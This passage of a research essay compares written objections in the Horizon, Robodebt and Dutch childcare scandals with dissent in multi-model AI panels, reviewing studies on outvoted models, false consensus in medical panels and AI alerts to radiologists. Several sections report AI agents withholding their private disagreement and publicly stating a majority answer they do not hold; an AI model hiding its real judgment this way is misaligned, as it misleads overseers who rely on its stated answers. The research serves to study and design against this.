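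Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that handled many of the Post Office's prosecutions. On June 28, 2013, a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, told him about two possible bugs in Horizon. Jenkins had known about them when he gave statements that the software was reliable. On July 8, Clarke advised the Post Office to review its past prosecutions. On July 15, he wrote that the Post Office had breached its duty to defendants, that people already convicted were entitled to know about the bugs, and that the Post Office should not use Jenkins as an expert again.

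Of the three objections, Clarke's had the quickest effect. The Post Office never again relied on Jenkins's evidence in a prosecution, according to its *Updated disclosure note in relation to the context for "The Clarke Advice"*. Cartwright King began reviewing cases within days. By November 26, 2013, it had sifted 308 files and fully examined 53 of them. It advised the Post Office to disclose the new information in 26 cases and to drop four prosecutions still under way. A second phase, which ended in September 2014, covered another 238 files. A report on Horizon's problems, which independent investigators had published on July 8, 2013, also contributed to these changes.

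Disclosure did not quickly clear people already convicted in Post Office prosecutions. At least seven of those whose cases went back to the courts in 2020 had received information through this review in 2013 or 2014 and were still waiting for a court to clear them.

The prospect of disclosure also gave some staff a reason to write less down. Clarke had recommended a weekly conference call to collect reports of Horizon's faults. On August 2 he wrote that he had been told that someone had ordered the minutes of one call destroyed, and that some participants wanted no minutes at all. The reasoning, he was told, was "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain". He replied that this was wrong in law and that destroying such records could be a crime. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became more guarded when they learned that the public would read their transcripts,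 but the people on these calls had more to fear, since their notes could help convicted people appeal.

Other lawyers saw Clarke's advice years before the sub-postmasters did. A senior barrister discussed it at length in a review for the Post Office in October 2013. In February 2015 the Post Office gave that review to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send convictions back to the courts. The commission waited for the High Court's findings on Horizon and referred its first cases in 2020. The Post Office did not give the appellants the advice itself until November 2020.

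In April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 of 42 appellants. The Post Office had already conceded that these 39 had not had fair trials, because of findings the High Court had made without seeing Clarke's advice. The advice mattered more for the second, graver question of whether the prosecutions were an affront to justice that should never have taken place. The Post Office admitted this in only four cases, but the court found it in all 39, partly because Clarke had needed to explain a prosecutor's basic duties as late as 2013, and partly because of how some staff had responded.

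### Prompt correction and later redress

A prompt correction stops an error before it harms more people, or reverses it in time to prevent most of the harm. Later redress, such as a refund, compensation or a quashed conviction, comes after people have lived with the consequences. Three of the 42 Horizon appellants died before the court heard their appeals. The table shows how long each case took from the written objection.

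| Case | Written objection | Main correction | First inquiry report or judgment to use the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014 | November 2019: government stops relying on averages alone (5 years) | July 2023 (8 years 8 months) |
| Dutch childcare benefits (CAF 11) | March 2017 | November 2019: committee recommends compensation (2 years 8 months) | December 2020 (3 years 9 months) |
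| Horizon | July 2013 | April 2021: court clears 39 people (7 years 9 months) | April 2021 (7 years 9 months) |

The dates of correction are not fully comparable. The Australian date marks a change of policy, the Dutch date only a recommendation, and the British date a court's decision on individual convictions. The table also leaves out what may have been an early success for Clarke. If the Post Office took the advice to drop the cases against four people, they escaped prosecution within months.

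None of the main corrections seems to have depended on the earlier written objections. The Australian government acted on new legal advice, the Donner committee recommended compensation before Palmen's memo surfaced, and the High Court's findings led the Post Office to concede that the trials had been unfair. The objections identified the errors well but did little to bring about their correction. They did help to show who had known what, and when. A document from 2014 is better evidence of this than an official's memory in 2022, and it makes it harder to argue that critics are judging with hindsight.

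Compensation can still be slow after responsibility is established. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow, adversarial claims process in which legal costs took up much of some settlements. A speaker in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, said during the 2025–26 session that the effort to compensate parents had lasted more than 2,000 days.

Earlier access to the objections might have helped the victims more than a better archive. A Robodebt recipient who could have shown a tribunal the government's own advice against averaging would have had a strong argument, and so would a parent with Palmen's memo. Each objection applied to a whole group, but it was stored with the department's or the lawyers' papers, not in the files of the people affected. When someone objects to a general rule, the welfare agency in the benefit case could avoid this problem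 by attaching the objection to every claim it decides under that rule.

### Written objections that were mistaken

Clarke mistakenly recommended that the review of past cases start with January 1, 2010, around the time an online version of Horizon replaced the original. The bugs known in 2013 were believed to affect only the online version. Clarke (2013) also mentioned cost and the Post Office's reputation, and reasoned that anyone convicted earlier would have finished their sentence by then. The start date excluded Hamilton, who had pleaded guilty in 2007, although Clarke had proposed the review to help people like her. The High Court later found serious faults in both versions of Horizon.

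The review could also go wrong in cases it did cover. In January 2014 Cartwright King advised that the Post Office did not need to disclose anything to Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster convicted in 2010. She was among the 39 people the court cleared in 2021.

In the Robodebt case, mistaken objections reached the right reader quickly. In January 2017 the Ombudsman's office sent DHS an outline of its report, which raised concerns about accuracy and fairness. Senior DHS officials objected strongly in emails to each other. One wanted to remove those sections and wrote of the scheme that there was "nothing wrong with it as designed". Another said the premise that the system was not working was incorrect. A colleague saw a chance to "effectively co-write the report", since the Ombudsman's office was short of time and might simply paste in the department's wording. These comments may have contributed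 to the Ombudsman's favorable conclusion in April. DHS had been invited to comment and had staff to draft replies overnight, while most people with a Robodebt bill had neither advantage.

These cases cannot show how often written objections are right or how often they work, because inquiries study decisions that ended badly. If an official objects to a sound system and managers ignore the objection, nobody investigates. Successful objections are also easy to miss. If DHS had really given up averaging in early 2015, Mason's email would have prevented the scandal, and hardly anyone outside his department would have read it.

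## How often is the outvoted AI model right, and does its objection survive?

Unlike inquiries into scandals, tests of model panels can show how often objections are right, because researchers give the models questions with known answers and check every vote. In the most detailed test, the outvoted model was right in about a quarter of the split votes. But models also drop correct answers during discussion, and then the final vote contains no objection.

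### Why models are wrong together

A majority vote improves on its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right about 90 percent of the time. If the three models instead fail on exactly the same questions and give the same wrong answers, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

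Real panels fall between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a panel is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between any two models' mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters and fifteen to 1.9, and adding more models never raises the figure above 2.

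Different models' errors can overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The weaker models would have lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat even if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the 87 percent figure is better evidence of shared error than the vote's lower score.

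At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the panel nearly always knew the answer. A record that contains the right answer among several wrong ones is useful only if a reader can tell which is right.

Shared errors do the most harm when there are only two possible answers. If four of ten models do a sum correctly and the other six each get a different wrong number, the right answer still has the most votes. If the models can only approve or reject a claim, all six mistaken votes go to the same side and outvote the four correct ones.

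Choosing more varied models reduces the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse panels with panels of similar ability on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten and more right answers on nine. On the tenth, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. A welfare agency might welcome that trade-off, because it can send undecided claims to a caseworker.

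### A quarter of the split votes

The panel that He and colleagues built consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It split on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 percent. The outvoted model was right in 47 percent of the splits on everyday common-sense questions, but in only 14 percent on a test of what a pronoun refers to.

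The majority was wrong on about 450 questions altogether. On about 275 of them, no model ended up with the right answer. Even a perfect judge of objections could therefore have corrected only about four in ten of the panel's mistakes, raising its accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

The other 511 objections were false alarms. If the panel had adopted the minority's answer in every split, its accuracy would have fallen by 19 points. A method that reverses majority decisions therefore has to pick out the correct objections, and it helps only if more than half of its reversals are right.

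### Reversing a majority from the debate log

The statistical program that He and colleagues trained on the debate logs, a type known as a classifier, reversed 48 majority decisions, 39 of them correctly and 9 wrongly. Its precision, the share of reversals that were right, was

39 / (39 + 9) = 81 percent.

Because each wrong reversal cancels a right one, the gain in accuracy was

(39 − 9) / 1,754 = 1.71 percentage points.

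The classifier failed to correct 136 of the 175 cases in which the minority was right. The researchers also had GPT-4o read each debate and choose the answer itself. It corrected far more mistakes than the classifier did, but it introduced more than it corrected.

| How the system treated split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Precision | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
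| Always adopt the minority's answer | 175 | 511 | 26% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 43% | −1.37 |
| Classifier using only the pattern of votes | 17 | 8 | 68% | +0.51 |
| Classifier using only how the models argued | 31 | 9 | 78% | +1.25 |
| Classifier using the full log | 39 | 9 | 81% | +1.71 |

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to GPT-4o's tendency to find the same wrong answers convincing as the models it was judging. The classifier relies most on counts of how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning, and never tries to answer the question itself. The researchers interpret this to mean that a majority deserves suspicion if the outvoted model attracted nearly as much agreement.

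Overconfidence may explain as much of the result as blind spots. The judge's reversals were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for reversals picked at random, so GPT-4o could recognize good objections to some extent but accepted too many. The researchers set the classifier's threshold for reversing a majority to give the largest gain while preserving at least 95 percent of the majority's correct answers, but they set no threshold for the judge. A more cautious judge might have helped. GPT-4o did help the classifier by marking the quality of each side's reasoning. Without those marks, the classifier's right reversals fell from 39 to 32 and its wrong ones from 9 to 7.

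A model reviewer may also do better with a narrower task. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that checks the evidence where the models' reasoning diverges, instead of choosing between whole debates. Having several models judge together looks less promising. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

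The classifier's gain of 1.71 points would probably be smaller on new questions. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each of the six sets of questions after seeing the results, and one set had only 33 split decisions. With a single threshold for all six, the best gain they found was 1.08 points. An agency would also need a stock of split decisions with known answers to set its own threshold.

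The table also shows that recording the pattern of votes, including how many models had changed sides, helped a little, while recording the course of the argument helped much more. The log was most useful where a reader can check an objection step by step. On school mathematics problems, the minority was right in 16 cases, and the classifier corrected 11 of them without making any wrong reversals. On common-sense questions, the minority was right in 54 cases, and the classifier corrected 3 of them and made 2 wrong reversals. The third model's point about the insurer's letter resembles the mathematics problems because an officer can check it by opening the file and seeing whether the letter is there.

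### Suppressed minorities in medical panels

In a larger study, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six panel systems on questions from six medical datasets, for a total of 14,400 cases. In some of these systems, a coordinating model reads the opinions of the "specialists" and writes the answer. A separate auditing model, Gemini 3 Flash, followed each case and checked for ten kinds of failure.

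In 5.11 percent of the audited cases, a minority view was correct but the system adopted the majority's wrong answer. In one of these cases, a model acting as a radiologist reported enlarged ventricles on a scan, two others considered them normal, and the final answer agreed with those two.

This figure seems far lower than the 25.5 percent in He and colleagues' study, but the two have different denominators. The 25.5 percent is a share of split votes, while the 5.11 percent is a share of all audited cases, including those in which nobody disagreed. (The audited cases number at most 12,451, because one of the systems passed its easier questions to a single model and the audit left those out.) The figure to compare with 5.11 percent is

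175 / 1,754 = 10.0 percent.

By this measure, the general panel lost a correct minority answer about twice as often as the medical ones. One likely reason is that each medical panel's members all ran on the same model, so they probably disagreed less often than three models from different companies.

The medical rate of 5.11 percent could also be too high or too low because the auditor made mistakes. Medical experts checked 400 of its findings across all ten kinds of failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings and found failures in 6 of the 200 negative ones. For a rare failure, negative findings greatly outnumber positive ones, so even a few missed failures per hundred negative findings could outnumber the false positives.

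Zhu and colleagues found that systems suppressed a correct minority in less than 4 percent of cases in the first round of combining opinions, but in 17 to 19 percent in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because several of the systems stop as soon as the models agree, so mostly contested cases reach a second round. The later rates are therefore closer to the share of split votes in which a correct minority was suppressed.

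The majority did not always win, either. In 29 percent of cases, the system relied on a role's title, such as "radiologist", instead of checking the evidence. In one case, two specialists stuck to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the coordinating model followed the radiologist. Since every role ran on the same model, the title did not indicate greater expertise.

Unanimous votes could also hide disagreement. In one case, three specialists chose the same option while applying incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating model treated this as a difference in terminology. As with a judge's concurrence, this kind of disagreement casts doubt on the reasoning, but a vote count would not reveal it.

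### Objections that disappear before the vote

The 175 cases from He and colleagues include only disagreements that lasted until the final vote. If a model started with the right answer and then joined the majority, making the vote unanimous, the case is not among them. In the benefit case, the third model might likewise find the insurer's letter, then read the other two answers and change its vote to "reject". An appeals officer who saw only the final 3–0 count would have no reason to suspect that any model had objected.

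Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, work out when a correct minority can still win. In their mathematical theory, each AI agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of others. Three rates determine what happens:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent who privately disagrees with the majority it sees will state the majority's answer anyway.
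- *a*, the internalization rate, is the chance that an agent who has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- *γ*, the net correction rate, measures how much more strongly open disagreement moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose an agent that sees only disagreement reconsiders with probability *k*, and ends up right with probability *r* when it does. Then *γ* = *kr* − *k*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *k*(2*r* − 1). If every such agent reconsiders and 80 percent of them end up right, *γ* is 0.6.

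The hardest case is a large group in which nearly everyone is wrong. The few agents who are right all face a wrong majority, and each round changes their number in two ways:

1. A share *c* of them withhold, and a share *a* of those adopt the wrong answer. The correct minority shrinks by *c* × *a*.
2. The remaining 1 − *c* state the right answer. They lead some wrong agents to correct themselves, while a few of the speakers change to the wrong answer. The minority grows on balance by (1 − *c*) × *γ*.

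The correct minority therefore spreads if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*. Solving for *c* gives the highest withholding rate at which it can still spread:

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If 100 agents are right among many thousands who are wrong, and 40 percent of the 100 withhold, the group loses 20 correct members and gains 36. That makes 116 after one round, and the right answer keeps spreading. If 70 percent withhold, the group loses 35 and gains 18, which leaves 83, and the right answer eventually dies out.

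Internalization matters because an agent who has adopted the majority's answer cannot object in a later round. If *a* rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.4. If *a* is zero, the threshold is 1, so the right answer can spread as long as some agents voice it. The formula assumes a large group in which each agent sees at least three others, so it does not apply directly to a panel of three.

### Tests on nine models

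To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues gave teams of four or five copies of the same model tasks in which the evidence was divided among the copies, much like the experiment with the airline pilots. In the main task, five agents chose between two job candidates. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one of its private findings. The researchers also asked each agent separately for an answer that no other agent would see.

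Agents withheld objections least often when they were told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and most often when they were told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it in public was costly. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its threshold, the less accuracy it gained over its first vote. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, one of them medical, but was unclear on a third. None of the instructions mentioned a record that somebody would read later, so the experiment is only indirect evidence on whether recording objections encourages models to voice them.

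The researchers' withholding rate includes every agent that had privately disagreed and then stated the majority's answer, even if its private answer had changed too. It therefore includes agents that no longer disagreed because the others had persuaded them with good evidence.

A second experiment on four of the models separated hidden disagreement from a real change of answer. When the researchers replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Ling 3.0 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. These newer models apparently hid little disagreement, and when they dropped an objection, they usually dropped it in private too.

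Models that reason at length before answering show the same tendency. They withheld less than the other models, but they privately adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above their thresholds under every instruction. With reasoning switched off in five models and reduced to the minimum in a sixth, all six gained more from discussion. Reasoning models also tended to share the findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence with the team but used it less well.

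The theory predicts how teams rank more accurately than it predicts their results. Teams that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the theory predicted, because agents disclosed private evidence, which it leaves out. The theory also assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see, which was true in fewer than half of the settings. An agency could use the theory to identify conditions that endanger a correct minority, but not to calculate a safe level of withholding for its own panel.

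Models do not always give way when they are outnumbered. In the logic puzzles used in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. But good reasoning did not guarantee influence. On puzzles of one size, teammates of the stronger GPT-5-mini reached the right answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for teammates of GPT-4.1-mini.

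### What remains after a model gives in

Researchers can look for a lost objection by asking a model for a private answer or by examining its internal activity. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) took the second approach with four openly available models, using questions that have an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Each model first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

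The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing. Among models that had given in, they checked whether the original middle step, here "Spain", ranked in the top 100 of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries, then subtracted the result for an unrelated step. They repeated the test with the model's own first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of original step, visible (points) | Trace of original step, hidden (points) |
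|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 | 25 |

The trace of "Spain" also appeared in models that had not answered before seeing the others' answers, so a model may produce it just by processing the question. The trace therefore does not prove that the model still represents Madrid as the answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original step, the original answer came back in up to 41 percent of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19 percent with the larger one. Strengthening an unrelated step brought it back in 8 to 9 percent. With Gemma and Llama, strengthening the original step had no effect.

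In a separate test, the researchers let copies of each model debate freely and inferred each copy's answer from its internal activity. For all four models, a vote on these inferred answers after the first round of debate was no more accurate than an ordinary vote. An operator might be able to use these internal traces to detect a shallow consensus, but cannot use them to tell which answer is right.

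The first two columns matter more for someone designing a panel. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it raised the share of questions on which it gave in from 8 to 89 percent. Two of the other models also gave in more often, and only Llama gave in less. Letting a model see its first answer may therefore protect its objection during the discussion, before any human reads the log. But Ni and Zou followed only models whose first answers were right, so their results do not show whether seeing a first answer also makes a model stick to a wrong one.

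### Facts that drop out of the discussion

An objection can survive as a vote even if the reasons for it are lost. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news topics. GPT-5 broke each topic into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. The researchers divided the facts among several agents, gave each agent an initial position, and let them talk for three rounds.

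The agents' opening statements contained nearly all the facts. By the third round, between about 22 percent and more than 72 percent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the topic and who could see whose messages. Discussion caused much of the loss. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19 percent of the critical facts over three rounds when they had no contact with each other, but 68 percent when all of them could read each other's messages. The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones, and in most cases GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the topic.

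Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but had little effect on whether they kept mentioning the facts. A panel may therefore still record a 2–1 vote after the outvoted model has stopped mentioning the insurer's letter.

A mixed panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts, while a panel of three GPT versions kept 36 percent. The mixed panel may have done better only because Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 keep more facts than GPT-4.1 does. Panels made up only of Gemini 3 or only of Qwen 3.5 kept 65 and 72 percent, respectively, when all the agents could read each other's messages.

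The losses can affect decisions. Wan and colleagues gave a panel only moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The panel's final judgment was wrong in 19 percent of them. This selection meant that the panel could only match the single model or do worse, and some of the errors may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

"Lost" here means absent from the agents' latest statements. The facts remained in the opening statements, where anyone with the full transcript could find them. A system that keeps only the last round, or a summary of it, discards them.

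### How far the results carry to current models

The main studies used these models:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4o as judge |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6V, Qwen-3, Qwen-3VL |
| Mansuri and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Ling 3.0 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, Seed 2.0 mini, Qwen3.8-27B, Mixtral 8x22B |
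| Ni and Zou | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-E4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 3, Qwen 3.5, with some tests of GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The finding that the outvoted model was right 25.5 percent of the time is the least likely to carry over, because it comes from small, older models. Stronger models would answer most of those questions correctly and disagree less often. When they did disagree, the outvoted model might be right more often or less often. Even with the same three models, the rate ranged from 14 to 47 percent across sets of questions.

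The results on dropped objections are more relevant to current systems. Mansuri and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2026, and the newer models in their second experiment changed their private answers along with their public ones. If stronger models do the same, their final votes will not show early disagreement, even though those votes match their private answers. But most of these experiments used short questions with a known answer. A welfare claim with a long file and an ambiguous rule may produce more disagreement, or a different kind.

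### What a log has to capture

The most important entry in the log is each model's first answer, with its reasons, written before the model sees any other answer. A panel like He and colleagues' already produces these first answers. In the benefit case, the log would show that the models began split 2–1, even if the final vote was 3–0.

The log should also record each later answer and the model's reason for any change. The stated reason may not be why the model changed its answer, but a reader can check whether the reason cites new evidence. If the third model switched after another model pointed out that the insurer's letter concerned a different claimant, the switch was sound. A caseworker should open the file if the third model switched without mentioning the letter again.

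Facts need to be recorded separately, because later statements tend to leave them out. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence that the agents can see throughout the discussion, though they did not test one. The welfare agency could list every document a model has cited, with the page and the model's name. The log should also record the reasons of each model in the majority separately, in case they are incompatible.

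A reader also needs to know the conditions under which the models agreed. A model that objected at first can end up joining a unanimous vote because it was told to value agreement or because the setup hid its own first answer. The log should therefore include each model's instructions and what it could see in each round.

Private answers are a lower priority. Collecting them doubles the number of requests during the discussion, because every model must be asked twice in each round. They might have exposed hidden disagreement in GPT-4o-mini, but they would mostly have repeated the public answers of the three newer models in Mansuri and colleagues' second experiment.

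## Do people catch more errors when they see an AI's objection?

A person can see an AI's objection live, before the decision is final, or as a stored objection, when reviewing the decision later.

Nearly all the research concerns objections that people see before a decision is made. These objections have helped people find errors when they pointed to something a person could check, such as a spot on a scan or a page in a file. In other experiments, they made people more doubtful but no more accurate. No known experiment has given reviewers the same closed files with and without the objection an AI raised at the time.

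### Alerts for radiologists

In Germany, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could use AI software. If a radiologist marked a scan as unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software objected with an alert that showed where to look. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

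| Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans that the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist had marked the scan as unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alerts that the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The 204 cancers were 12 percent of all those found in this group. A second radiologist also read each scan and might have flagged some of them, although Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them all. A comparison with women whose scans nobody read with the software is more informative. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using it. Radiologists therefore seem to have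 been more accurate with the software, since greater suspicion alone would have led them to recall more healthy women.

The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, and some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal. The researchers weighted the cases to correct for this. Their comparison also includes the effect of the "normal" tags, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts. MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial, also found more cancers with AI support, but it used software to assign each scan to one or two radiologists, so it didn't test objections.

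Finding more cancers may have led to unnecessary treatment for some women, because 61 of the 204 were at an early stage that does not always become invasive. When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had been correct.

### When an alert prompts a second look

In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), Browning, Colling and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on 386 biopsy cases at two English hospitals. A pathologist wrote and locked a draft diagnosis before seeing the software's assessment. If the two differed by more than a set amount, the hospital had to settle the disagreement before issuing the report.

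The pathologists changed 21 of the 386 reports. Two of the changes were to the diagnosis, and the other 19 were to the cancer's grade, which runs from 1 to 5 and indicates how aggressive the cancer is. Five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's treatment. In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the software's, so the objection helped mainly by starting a review. In one of these cases, the pathologist had chosen grade 2 and the software grade 5, and the final report gave grade 3.

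The study shows that diagnoses changed, but it doesn't show how much accuracy rose, because the researchers had no independent standard to compare the final reports with. A second opinion without the software might also have changed some of the diagnoses.

One pathologist's behavior changed before the software had raised any objection. The pathologist had seen a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably harmless, and was considering an extra laboratory test. Knowing the software would check the slide next, the pathologist expected it to support ordering the test. It did, and the test led to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates a possible drawback of expecting an objection. People may prepare more carefully, or they may leave a doubt for the software to raise.

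### Sending the objection to another reader

An institution can also send an AI's objection to someone other than the person who made the decision. *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers* (Kim et al., 2024) describes software that checked 40,532 American mammograms and flagged 2,296 that a radiologist had cleared. A breast imaging specialist reviewed the flagged scans and discussed any disagreement with the first radiologist. According to DeepHealth, which sells breast screening software, this led to the detection of 41 more cancers, or about one for every 1,000 women screened. A specialist rereading 2,296 cleared scans picked at random would also have found some cancers, though probably far fewer.

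*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of this approach, reports that after five American practices introduced it, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, while the share of women recalled rose from 10.6 to 11.1 percent. These results are harder to interpret because the radiologists who read the scans first had also begun using the software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the objections. Most of the researchers worked for DeepHealth.

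In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used software as an extra reader after the usual two, with radiologists reviewing the scans it flagged. They estimate that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

These figures count only objections that succeeded. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could also count correct objections that failed, because they used old scans from 45,602 British women whose later health they knew. They replaced the second human reader with Google's software and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to settle the disagreements (arbitration). The table compares this arrangement with the usual two human readers.

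| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged among cancers found at that screening | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Flagged among cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| Flagged among cancers found at the next screening | 13% | 6% | 34% | 8% |
| Cleared among women without cancer | 91% | 97% | 88% | 97% |

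Before arbitration, the human and the software together flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have been found later, at least twice the share that two humans flagged. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, along with most of the false alarms. The final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers, but the software cut initial human readings by almost half.

The arbitrators overruled the software's correct objections for 93 women. For 84 of them, the researchers knew where the cancer was and could check the software's marks on the scan. In 36 of these cases, the software had marked only the wrong place. The woman did have cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the marked spot would have found no good reason to agree with the software. In another 24 cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly, with no distracting marks elsewhere, and the arbitrators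 still overruled it. Some of those cancers may have been too faint on the scan to justify a recall.

A welfare agency could face both problems. Suppose the third model votes to approve the claim but cites an irrelevant bank transfer instead of the insurer's letter. A caseworker who checks the transfer may uphold the rejection. Even if the model cites the letter, the caseworker may dismiss a good argument.

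### Explanations that argue the other side

People may follow an AI's wrong answer when the AI explains it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing people an explanation from another model that disagrees may help.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested this on hotel reviews. Each participant read 20 reviews and decided which were genuine and which came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. A model gave its prediction for each review, and was wrong on 8 of the 20. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of the following:

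- the prediction alone;
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted;
- the same, plus the opposite prediction from a second model and the words that supported that;
- the prediction, with the first model's evidence for both answers highlighted.

Among the 178 participants analyzed, those who saw the second model's objection followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting explanation. Showing evidence on both sides from a single model worked less well, so the objection's effect did not come only from the extra information. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and trust in the AI was lowest among those who saw the objection.

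The researchers did not report separately how often people followed the model when it was right. The possible answers were only "real" and "deceptive", so accuracy depends on two rates:

accuracy = [8 × (1 − overreliance) + 12 × correct reliance] / 20

Overreliance is the share of the model's 8 wrong answers that people followed, and correct reliance is the share of its 12 right answers that they followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an objection lowers overreliance from 60 to 45 percent. People then get an average of 1.2 more of those 8 reviews right. If their overall accuracy stays the same, they must get 1.2 more of the other 12 wrong, so correct reliance falls by 10 percentage points.

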